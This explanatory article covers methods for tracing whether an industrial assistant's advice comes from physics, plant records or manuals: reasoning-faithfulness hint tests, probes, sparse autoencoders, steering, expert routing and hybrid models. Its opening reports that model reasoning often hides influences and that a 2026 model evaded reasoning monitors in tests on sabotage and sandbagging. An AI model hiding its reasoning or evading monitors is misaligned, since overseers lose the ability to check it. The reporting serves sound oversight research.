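An engineer can also ask the assistant why it gave the advice. Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may mention the margin, the manual and the earlier shutdowns, but it comes from the same network as the advice and can leave out what influenced that advice.

To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers add a misleading hint to the question. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's output mentions it. For the compressor, an engineer could add a note that the shift supervisor wants the valve closed, then see whether the advice changes without mentioning the supervisor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4 percent, the reasoning acknowledged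 the hint but the answer did not. In 11.8 percent, neither did. An operator who sees only the final explanation would therefore miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives less help in detecting misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it evaded the programs that monitor its reasoning, though most of these tests instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The tests concerned sabotage and deliberate underperformance, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an assistant would correctly name the manual as its source.

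Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about the precedent. They feared that other companies would adopt and extend Astra's architecture until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

There is still a good case for reading the reasoning. OpenAI continues to monitor it, while calling for auditing methods that don't rely on it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. The hint experiments support that description. When the hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it almost 88 percent of the time, far more often than the answers did, but left it out in the remaining cases. If the reasoning mentions the supervisor's note, there is good reason to suspect that the note mattered, but silence about it is only weak evidence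 that it didn't.

An engineer can also test the reasons an assistant writes down. If the assistant writes that it recommends opening the valve because the margin is 8 percent and the manual requires 10, its advice should change when the flow reading rises to 5,600, and change back when the manual's requirement then rises to 15 percent. If the advice stays the same throughout, the stated reasons did not determine it.

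## Looking for physics inside a trained network

External tests can't easily show whether a network calculates the surge margin or recognises past shutdowns, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The claim that a recommendation used physics means that some of these numbers represent physical quantities and that later layers combine them as a physical law requires.

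### What counts as using a physical law

The flow at which a compressor surges depends on how fast its wheel turns. Suppose the two are proportional, which is roughly right for a centrifugal machine, and that surge begins at 5,000 cubic metres per hour when the wheel makes 10,000 revolutions per minute. With $Q$ for the flow and $N$ for the speed, the surge flow and the margin are

$$Q_s = 0.5\,N, \qquad m = \frac{Q - Q_s}{Q_s}.$$

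A network that uses this law must meet three conditions. First, some combination of its activations must track the surge flow. Second, later layers must compare that quantity with the measured flow as the formula does, so raising flow and speed by the same percentage must leave the advice unchanged. Third, the advice must respond when an engineer changes the network's internal value for the surge flow but leaves all the readings the same. At a measured flow of 5,400, changing that value from 5,000 to 4,700 raises the margin from 8 to 15 percent, so the advice must switch from opening the valve to waiting.

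At 10,000 revolutions, a network that has only learned "open the valve below 5,500" gives the same advice as one that has learned the law. If the plant always ran at that speed, both rules fit its archive equally well. At 8,000 revolutions surge begins at 4,000, so a flow of 4,600 leaves a margin of 15 percent. A network using the law would then advise waiting, while one using the simpler rule would advise opening the valve.

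All this assumes that the inputs determine the answer. *Input-schema identifiability limits in physics-informed surrogates for mechanics-governed flow* (2026) argues that developers often don't check whether they do. If a flow model receives only the shape of a channel, no amount of training can teach it the part of the flow that depends on boundary conditions, yet its overall score can look plausible because the shape predicts another part. Likewise, a compressor network can't correct the surge flow for a lighter gas if none of its readings indicate which gas it is handling.

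### Three grades of evidence

| Evidence | Test on the compressor network | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the variable | A fitted formula recovers the surge flow from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing the variable has the right effect | Replacing 5,000 with 4,700 turns "open" into "wait" | Whether this works in unfamiliar conditions |
| The law holds outside the training range | The advice is right at 8,000 revolutions, a speed absent from training | Where the network learned it |

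A probe is a small model that predicts a known quantity $s$ from the activations $h$. Researchers run the network on many cases, fit

$$s \approx w\cdot h + b,$$

and check the fit on new cases. They usually keep the probe linear because a more powerful one could calculate the quantity itself.

Even a linear probe can be misleading. The distance to surge, $Q - 0.5N$, is a weighted sum of two readings, so a linear probe will score perfectly on any layer that passes both readings along, whether or not the network computes the distance. The usual control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs. If that probe does equally well, the score on the layer is not evidence that the network computes the distance.

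Interventions test whether the network uses what the probe found. Patching copies activations from one run into another, as van Dort and Heuss did with citations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) shows that steering can be less successful than decoding. The paper fitted the release dates of songs, films and books to a language model's activations, then pushed the activations towards other years. The model's completions moved to the new year with only some success.

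Few networks have passed tests of the third grade. The National Academies report chapter *Foundation Models and Traditional Modeling* (2025) notes that foundation models have not yet been shown to generalise across geometries, boundary conditions and abrupt transitions such as shocks or the onset of turbulence. Conventional solvers handle these routinely. Surge is also an abrupt transition, and plant archives rarely contain examples of it.

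### Why a part of a network rarely belongs to one source

A single unit in a trained network often responds to several unrelated concepts. This happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with the others. Units therefore rarely divide into separate groups for physics, history and documents. If they did, an auditor could switch off one group and see how the recommendation changed.

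Two units can represent three concepts. Let "small surge margin" be the direction $(1, 0)$, "bearing vibration" $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and "overdue maintenance" $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the activations by its direction, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. If only the margin is small, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, so the concepts are not confused. If the bearing vibrates as well, the activations add up to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and the readings become ½, ½ and 0, so both concepts look half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works well when the concepts seldom occur together. Even then, switching off the first unit would disturb all three concepts.

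Even if researchers separated the concepts inside the network, they still would not know which source each one came from. A small surge margin, for example, appears in the simulated tables, the plant records and the text of the manual. If computing the margin reduces the loss on both simulated data and plant records, training on either strengthens the same circuit, or set of connected parts. Disabling that circuit would spoil the advice whichever source had built it.

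### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activations $h$ of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of features $a$, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$a = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d .$$

Researchers train it to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

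The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each case with only a few of them. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would have three features for the two units.

Most of this work concerns language models. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Chronos, a forecasting model that converts readings into 4,096 discrete levels, and claims to be the first to do this for a time-series foundation model. Moving to numerical data calls for caution because, as *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) points out, text already contains human concepts, while a network trained on physical fields has to infer any concepts from the behaviour of the numbers. The network's features may therefore be useful without matching anything an engineer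 would name.

An attribution graph traces how features lead to one answer. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features approximate the layers that process each word or reading separately. They run one question through the original network, record which features are active, and keep the attention weights (attention patterns) from that run. For each layer they add an error term, the difference between the layer's original output and the approximation, so that the replacement gives exactly the original answer.

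With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's activity times the weight of the link between them. If "low flow" has an activity of 2 and connects to "near surge" with a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2. If "near surge" receives 1.5 in total, the remaining 0.3 comes from other features or the error term. The researchers then remove the weak links and test the rest by altering the same features in the original network.

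The replacement reproduces the answer perfectly, but its error terms have no names, so any part of the answer that passes through them stays unexplained. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the network combined those readings. It covers only one question, and a graph that is right at 10,000 revolutions could be wrong at 8,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every such explanation as a simpler surrogate for the network, with an error that researchers must measure on the questions they care about.

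Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) note in *LAWFUL* that attribution graphs identify which connections matter but do not measure how a continuous quantity, such as a velocity, is written, transformed and read as it passes through the network. An auditor could find a link from "low flow" to "near surge" and still not know whether the network divides by the surge flow.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity

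Planetary orbits are a good test because two different theories predict them. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse. Newton derived the ellipse from a force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and star and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that only has to predict the next position could rely on either theory, or on neither.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The 109-million-weight network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they fine-tuned it to output forces, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

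They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to describe what it had learned. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The task was feasible, because symbolic regression found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simpler method. That method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and based its predictions on the two most similar known cases.

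Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how that can happen. They took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict moves, but not the whole board.

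They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law surely appears many times in such models' training data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were not told that the numbers were forces and had to guess which law to apply.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue against testing a network by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment with the weights frozen and fitted a linear probe to the activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the decoded forces correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. After fine-tuning on data in which every star had the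 same mass, the network's activations tracked speed and distance less well than before.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look as if it had already learned physics when it hadn't. On simulated supernovae, where the networks predicted badly to begin with, Internò and colleagues' probe found almost no trace of the internal energy, with a best correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by adding information the network had lacked. So neither a good nor a bad result after fine-tuning proves what the network had learned beforehand.

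The evidence for hidden knowledge also has gaps. The decoded forces were off by 24.5 percent on average. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contains $1/r^2$, but adds it to a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply $1/r^2$. The activations tracked something like the force, but the formula does not meet the condition that the variables combine as the law requires. Decoding the force also does not show whether the network uses it to predict the next position.

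One of the fluid experiments has a weaker control than the orbit test. The probe recovered the energy of a turbulent gas as 1.48 times its pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. But pressure was among the network's inputs, so a formula with a single weight for pressure could have come close without the network. The raw-input control instead fitted weights to the whole flattened grid, which is much harder, so its low correlation of 0.32 is weak evidence of what the network added.

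In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found causes of the original failure in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it had to work out distances from an imprecise map. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the coordinates themselves, added noise to make long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions a network was given.

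When the network saw only two past positions, a probe decoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The same kind of network came closer to Newton's or Kepler's description depending on how many past positions it saw, and the Keplerian version made more accurate long-range predictions. That version still contains some physics, since an ellipse exactly describes the orbit of a planet around a single star, but the description fails when something else pulls on the planet. Both quantities were also fairly easy to decode in both networks, so a probe for only one of them could have supported either interpretation.

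Changing the training can bring a network closer to the law without reaching it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), relative coordinates and a different way of learning from time raised the cosine between predicted and true force directions from 0.337 to 0.544. A perfect prediction scores 1, and 0.544 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without refitting, the cosine fell to 0.413, although doubling the mass should strengthen the force and leave it pointing at the star.

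### Steering a simulation

Fear and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that a network can represent physical concepts in a usable form. They studied Walrus, a large transformer trained on 15 terabytes of simulations, from fluids and exploding stars to chemical reactions. To find a direction for vortices, they averaged the network's activations over flows with vortices, did the same for smooth flows, and subtracted:

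$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{vortex}} - \bar h_{\text{smooth}} .$$

Subtracting this direction while Walrus predicted a swirling flow made the vortices disappear. That could have a trivial explanation, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, and suppressing all change would also keep the flow smooth. Adding the direction to a smooth flow produced vortices, which is harder to explain this way. Other directions made fluids mix faster or slower, and made the whole simulation run ahead or lag behind.

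The directions also worked in systems other than those they were derived from. The vortex direction created rotating structures along the shock fronts of a compressible gas, where one would expect them. It also turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction with no flowing fluid. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract concept of rotation. But the chemical result could also mean that the direction controls a visual pattern rather than the physics of a fluid.

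They leave this open. When they kept the spatial layout of the vortex direction, subtracting it inverted the pressure field, although weaker rotation should have flattened it. Averaging the direction over space removed the problem. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such a strong push that the pressure and velocity became unphysical. Their evidence is mostly images, and a natural next step would be to measure whether a steered flow still conserves mass and momentum. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports interventions that changed a video model's internal representation of physical plausibility, but leaves turning the altered activations back into video to future work.

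Forecasting models, which are closer to what a plant would use, also respond to steering. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) used the difference between activations for waves and for constant series to push two families of models towards periodic forecasts. *time2time* (2025) replaced the average and spread of one series' activations with those of another to simulate rare events. These interventions control the shape of a curve, and a forecast can be steered to rise or oscillate without satisfying any mass or energy balance.

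For a plant, it matters more how a forecast responds when somebody moves a valve. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), Won tested three forecasting models on simulated systems and four measured engineering systems. Compared with classical methods, the models' responses to changed inputs were too weak and had the wrong shape. A repair that included 26 minutes of fine-tuning on artificial data improved these responses but made ordinary forecasts worse.

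*Forecasting Associations* itself asks whether such responses are causal effects or only associations. Operators open the compressor's recycle valve when surge is close, so in the archive an open valve often comes shortly before a shutdown. A network could learn to forecast trouble from an open valve, even though opening the valve prevents it.

### A network that passes most of the tests

Chen and colleagues tested a law directly. A radar wave that bounces off a moving body returns at a shifted frequency,

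$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the body's speed towards or away from the radar and $\lambda$ the wavelength. Their network receives the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar signal. Its training data consisted of recorded movements and radar measurements, and listed neither $v$ nor $f$.

They multiplied the part of the movement towards or away from the radar by a factor between −1.16 and 1.16, the range in which the radar can measure speed. Under the law, the average frequency shift must change by the same factor. The network scored 0.988 out of 1 for agreement with the law on random walks of a kind absent from its training. Rescaling sideways movement should have no effect, and it had very little.

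Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts responsible. They copied the activations of 9 of the network's 18 components from the run with changed movement into the original run, which recovered 91 percent of the score. The other nine hardly responded. A linear probe found almost no trace of speed before the layer that compares different moments (R² of 0.019), but decoded it fairly well from the combined output of that layer's selected components and one from an earlier layer (0.761).

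Most of the effect came from the attention patterns. Copying only these patterns lowered the agreement score by 0.35, and copying only the values they combine lowered it by 1.31. Chen and colleagues infer that the network adjusts which moments it compares, using short gaps for fast movement and longer ones for slow movement. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns would leave out much of this mechanism.

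The network no longer followed the law closely at speeds outside the radar's range. The cause is unclear because the training data contains no such speeds and the radar could not measure them. The experiment also used a small network and a law with one simple proportion, and it only rescaled existing movements of the whole body. Surge depends on several quantities at once, so an equivalent test would have to vary them separately.

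### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Vafa and colleagues judge a network by how it extends its knowledge to new tasks, and they consider an accurate predictor that can't do so a pattern matcher. Internò and colleagues argue that the network may already contain the knowledge in a form that fine-tuning destroys. They disagree about whether failure on a new task shows that the network lacks the law, and whether decoding the force shows that the network has learned it. An intervention on the frozen network would test both inferences.

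Newton's law makes an exact prediction for this intervention. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{n+1} \approx 2\vec r_n - \vec r_{n-1} + \vec a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In the units that Liu and colleagues use, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Gravity therefore moves the next position 0.04 towards the star, compared with motion in a straight line. If researchers double the force that the probe decodes inside the network, the predicted position should move by another 0.04. At distance 2 the acceleration is a quarter as large, and the extra movement should be only 0.01.

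If the predictions shift by these amounts, including for star masses absent from training, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the network uses the force. If changing the force doesn't affect the predictions but changing the size of the ellipse does, the network uses Kepler's description. If no change has a regular effect, the decoded force is probably a by-product, though the network might also store the force in a form that a linear edit can't alter.

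A test without probes can check for that last possibility. Researchers can change the planet's velocity suddenly halfway through the sequence, as if an engine had fired, and have the network predict the next positions. A network that computes forces needs only two observations after the change to predict them correctly, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole sequence will make errors until the old positions are no longer in its input.

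The two sides could still disagree about partial success. A network might follow the law within 5 percent for familiar stars but only within 40 percent for unfamiliar ones. Whether it then knows the law depends partly on how we define knowing. A plant can avoid the argument by deciding beforehand how much error it will accept for each gas, speed and pressure.

### Why a physical mechanism does not reveal its source

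If an engineer finds the surge flow inside the compressor network, changes it, and sees the advice respond exactly as the formula predicts, the advice comes from physics in the sense of mechanism. But the network could still have learned the relation $Q_s = 0.5N$ from simulated tables, from plant records at different speeds, or from a page that states it, just as the slope of 1.8 in the one-weight fit could have come from any source with that slope.

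The experiments above show that networks can learn physical representations from different sources. The radar network learned from measurements alone and Walrus from simulations alone. Researchers know where each network's physics came from only because each was trained on a single kind of data. A developer who writes an equation into a network's structure also knows where that part of the network's physics came from.

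Errors can sometimes identify a source. Suppose an engineer decodes a surge flow of 4,700 from the network, the figure from the uncalibrated simulator, and shows by intervention that the advice depends on it. The old simulated tables are then the most likely source, and retraining without them would test this. A decoded value of 5,000 wouldn't help identify the source, because every correct source contains it.

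## Separate parts inside one model

A developer can try to keep physics, historical data and documents separate during training, so that nobody has to work out afterwards which source shaped which part of the network. The result is still one model with one output, but an auditor can switch off some of its parts or read them separately. Each such design lets the auditor answer a different version of the question of where a recommendation came from, often a narrower one than the design's description suggests.

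### Experts trained together

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feedforward part with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score $s_i$, turns the scores into probabilities, and adds up the outputs of the $k$ most probable experts:

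$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

With three experts, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If $k = 2$, the model does not run the third expert for this token. The purpose is to save computation, since a large model then uses only a fraction of its weights at each step.

A list of the router's choices doesn't reliably identify whether a compressor model's recommendation came from physics, the archive or manuals, although the name "mixture of experts" suggests a separate expert for each. The router receives activations without file names. Simulated and measured pressures produce similar activations, so they tend to go to the same expert, and both then change that expert's weights.

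Training even works against a division by source. Developers add a load-balancing loss so that the router doesn't send everything to a few experts:

$$L_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ its average probability. Take two experts and a batch that contains only a manual. If the router confidently sends the whole manual to one expert, the loss is 2. If it splits the manual evenly, the loss is 1. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that small batches therefore push text on one subject apart. Large batches don't necessarily help, because, as Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, point out, the standard implementation computes this loss over only a few documents at a time.

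*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) looked for subject experts in an early open model and found no obvious pattern. The model used its experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts, but it always sent indentation in computer code to the same ones. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in a standard mixture they trained, with clusters such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

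Later studies differ on what the experts do instead. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues found that the features of one expert are somewhat related but far from forming a single subject. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics. The features would cover one topic if the expert had a single subject, and about 16.6 if they were assigned at random. The averages were 10.8 for the open model OLMoE and 11.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

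The best evidence for specialisation by meaning comes from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that tokens from one pattern of reasoning tend to go to similar experts. But the experts that R1 used most often for the word "Wait" also handled "microscope" and "crystal". *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that nobody should expect routing to follow human categories unless the developer trains the model to route that way.

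*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that, in earlier experiments on synthetic data, experts could separate on their own when the data fell into clearly distinct groups. In an industrial model, the clearest division would probably be between numbers and words. Some experts would then handle both simulated tables and the archive's sensor readings, while others would handle both maintenance logs and manuals, so the experts would be divided by the data's format rather than its source.

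### Grouping experts by document

Wang and colleagues trained a model, EMO, specifically to develop separate parts. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 per token. During training, the program averages the router's probabilities over a document, picks the pool of experts with the highest averages, and restricts every token in the document to that pool. It also computes the load-balancing loss over many documents, so that different documents use different experts while each document stays within its pool.

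The resulting groups correspond to topics such as health or US politics. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for the standard mixture. Keeping an eighth lowered accuracy by about 3 points, compared with 15. The full model did about as well as the standard one on most tests, but on school mathematics problems it scored 12.0 and the standard model scored 13.9.

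They suggest that developers could use the groups to audit a model. If it answers a mathematics question with experts for creative writing, something may be wrong. They did not test this, and for the compressor it would reveal little about the recommendation's source. A simulation report, a shutdown log and a manual page about surge share a topic, so all three would probably use the same experts. The router's choices record which weights took part in an answer, which is a small part of the mechanism, but not which data shaped those weights.

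Removing an expert from a jointly trained model doesn't reveal this either. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of OLMoE's eight active experts, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers it tested, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 8 percent. In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431, equivalent to a drop of about 35 percent. An auditor who removed a single expert from a middle layer could easily conclude that it contributed nothing, when other experts may have made up for its absence. Leave-one-out has the same problem with redundant sources.

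### Experts trained separately

Removing an expert is much more informative if each expert has learned from only one collection of data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner receives a copy, duplicates its feedforward parts, and trains the duplicate as a new expert on private data while the original feedforward parts and the attention layers stay frozen. The owner also trains one row of the router, a list of numbers that determines which inputs go to the new expert. The developer then adds all the experts and rows to the public model, and can remove an owner's data by deleting the corresponding expert and row.

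Suppose a developer builds the compressor assistant this way, with separate experts for simulations, the archive and manuals. Each expert was trained without the others' data, so deleting the archive's expert leaves exactly the model the developer would have built without the archive. The difference in advice is the archive's true training influence, found without gradients, curvature estimates or retraining. An auditor can also run all eight combinations of the three sources. Each combination includes the public model, so even one with a single source can still process and generate text.

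Removal is exact only if the model's builders skip an optional last step in Shi and colleagues' method. That step tunes all the rows of the router together, using public texts chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data, so the rows that remain after a deletion still carry traces of the deleted expert. Skipping the step lowered the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3, a small loss if a plant needs exact removals.

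Keeping the data apart can also lower performance. On a smaller version with four data sets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a mixture trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5. The joint model used about twice as much computation, though, and with equal computation and half the data it scored 46.3. The public model alone scored 36.9. So separate training kept most of the benefit of the additional data, but lost some of the transfer that is the main argument for a single network.

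To test removal, Shi and colleagues deleted the expert trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, and its other scores hardly changed. But the public model, trained on data filtered to exclude news articles, scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Most of the ability must have come from other web text or from articles that the filter missed. Deleting the news expert therefore shows only what it adds to the public model. The public model contributed much less in mathematics, where it scored 8.2 and the complete model scored 48.5.

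An industrial assistant would probably show both patterns. Public web text explains surge and recycle valves, so the base might advise opening the valve even with no experts attached. Every combination of sources would then give the same advice, and all three contributions would be zero. The base's knowledge would still be a mixture of textbooks, accident reports and manuals, as hard to separate as in any other single network. For a fact specific to one plant, such as its seven shutdowns, deleting the relevant expert should give a much clearer result.

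The experts also depend on the base. When Shi and colleagues trained them without the frozen public model beside them, the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3. *FlexMoRE* (2026), which builds on FlexOlmo, allows an expert to be a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to the weights of a full-size expert, usually the public one. This saves memory but makes the dependence stronger, because an adapter can't be used without the weights it modifies.

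Training the experts separately does not separate the content of their data. If engineers calibrated the simulator on the archive, the calibration's corrections remain in the simulation expert even after the developer deletes the expert trained on the archive.

### A physics equation with a learned correction

Hybrid models keep physics outside the weights altogether. The developer writes down an equation with an adjustable parameter and trains a network to supply whatever the equation misses:

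$$y = \theta f(x) + g(x).$$

Here $f$ is the known physics, $\theta$ is a physical constant that training fits to data, and $g$ is the network. Since the two terms add up to the output, a vendor could print both beside every recommendation and call the first the share that comes from physics.

Suppose the data follow $y = 5x$ exactly and the physics is $f(x) = x$. Training might find $\theta = 5$ and $g(x) = 0$, which gives physics 100 percent of the credit. It might also find $\theta = 3$ and $g(x) = 2x$, in which case physics gets 60 percent. With $\theta = 8$ and $g(x) = -3x$, the share is 160 percent. In general, every value of $\theta$ fits perfectly as long as

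$$g(x) = (5-\theta)\,x .$$

All these models make the same prediction for every $x$, so more measurements of $x$ and $y$ cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable if it can differ between such models. A flexible network makes this problem almost unavoidable because it can reproduce any part of the equation.

For the compressor, the choice changes the explanation of the advice. One model could calculate the surge flow as $0.5N$, where $N$ is the speed, with no correction. Another could calculate it as $0.47N$ and have the network add $0.03N$. At 10,000 revolutions per minute, both give a surge flow of 5,000 cubic metres per hour, and at the present flow of 5,400 both advise opening the valve. The first model's advice follows from the equation alone. The second model's equation gives a surge flow of 4,700 and a margin of 15 percent, which would lead to advice to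 wait, so its advice to open the valve depends on the learned correction.

### Choosing the smallest correction

The usual remedy is to let physics explain as much as possible. Yin and colleagues developed a method called APHYNITY, which *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) describes. It models how a system changes over time as the sum of a physical term $F_p$ and a learned term $F_a$, and looks for the smallest learned term that still fits:

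$$\min \lVert F_a \rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dX}{dt} = F_p(X) + F_a(X).$$

In the example above, the average of $g(x)^2$ is $(5-\theta)^2$ times the average of $x^2$. This is smallest at $\theta = 5$, so the method attributes everything to physics.

The answer is unique if the physical models under consideration form a Chebyshev set. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022), a thesis that covers the method, defines this as a set that contains exactly one nearest point to any given point. The models $\theta x$ form such a set if $\theta$ can take any value. But if the compressor has one of two possible wheels, so that $\theta$ is either 3 or 5, and the data follow $y = 4x$, then the corrections $x$ and $-x$ are equally small, and the penalty does not determine whether the physics share is 75 percent or 125 percent.

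Even a unique split between the equation and the correction can be wrong. Suppose the manufacturer measured a surge flow of $0.47N$ on a test stand, and the inlet piping at the plant raises it by $0.03N$. The smallest correction that fits the plant's data is zero, with $\theta = 0.5$. The piping's effect is then attributed to the equation, although it was found only in the plant's data. Fixing $\theta$ at 0.47 before training would give the right split, but that value has to come from outside the training data.

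The error follows a simple rule. The penalty picks the split in which the product of $f$ and $g$ averages to zero over the training data. If the missing effect is $h(x)$ and the true constant is $\theta_0$, the fitted constant is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\overline{h f}}{\overline{f^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. Physics therefore absorbs whatever part of the missing effect resembles it. Take $y = 3x + x^2$, with $f(x) = x$ and the missing effect $x^2$. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted constant is $3 + \tfrac14 / \tfrac13 = 3.75$. If they reach from 0 to 2, it is 4.5. The true constant is 3 in both cases. An engineer can use this as a warning sign by fitting the model separately on low and high loads. If a supposed constant of nature changes with the load, it has probably absorbed something else.

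Sometimes the penalty works well. *MetaPhysiCa* (2023) tested APHYNITY on a pendulum with friction, giving it an equation that left friction out:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\alpha^2 \sin\varphi ,$$

with $\varphi$ the angle, $\omega$ its rate of change and $\alpha$ the constant to fit. The network has to supply the friction, which in the simplest case is $-\gamma\omega$. Over a complete swing, the product $\omega\sin\varphi$ averages to almost zero if the friction is light, because it is the rate of change of $-\cos\varphi$, which returns nearly to its starting value. Gravity and friction then separate almost perfectly. If the records contained only the downward half of each swing, friction would always oppose gravity, and the fit would make gravity look weaker than it is.

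In theory, APHYNITY recovers the correct split and the proper physical parameters under mild conditions. The pendulum example shows that this also depends on the data, because the "correct" split is defined as the one with the smallest correction. Plant archives resemble the half swings more than the full ones because operators keep a compressor within a narrow range and move several settings together, so an effect missing from the equation often rises and falls with the equation's output.

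Even a correct split doesn't separate physics from historical data. The equation supplies the form $\theta f(x)$, but the value of $\theta$ usually comes from plant records. If a flow meter reads too low for a year, the error can enter the term that the vendor labels as physics. The sum shows how the model computed its output, but not how much that output would change without those records.

Developers can avoid the split by building a law into the network's structure, for example so that every forecast conserves energy. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, notes that such guarantees rely on the assumed structure being right and can weaken when some of the physics is missing. Even a network that always respects the mass balance could recommend opening or closing the recycle valve on the basis of past shutdowns alone, because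 gas obeys the balance in either case.

### A model that reports its own attributions

In February 2026, the startup Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion weights that is designed to explain its output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it generates to the words in its input, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The three claims differ in strength, and the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is more cautious about tracing tokens to training data.

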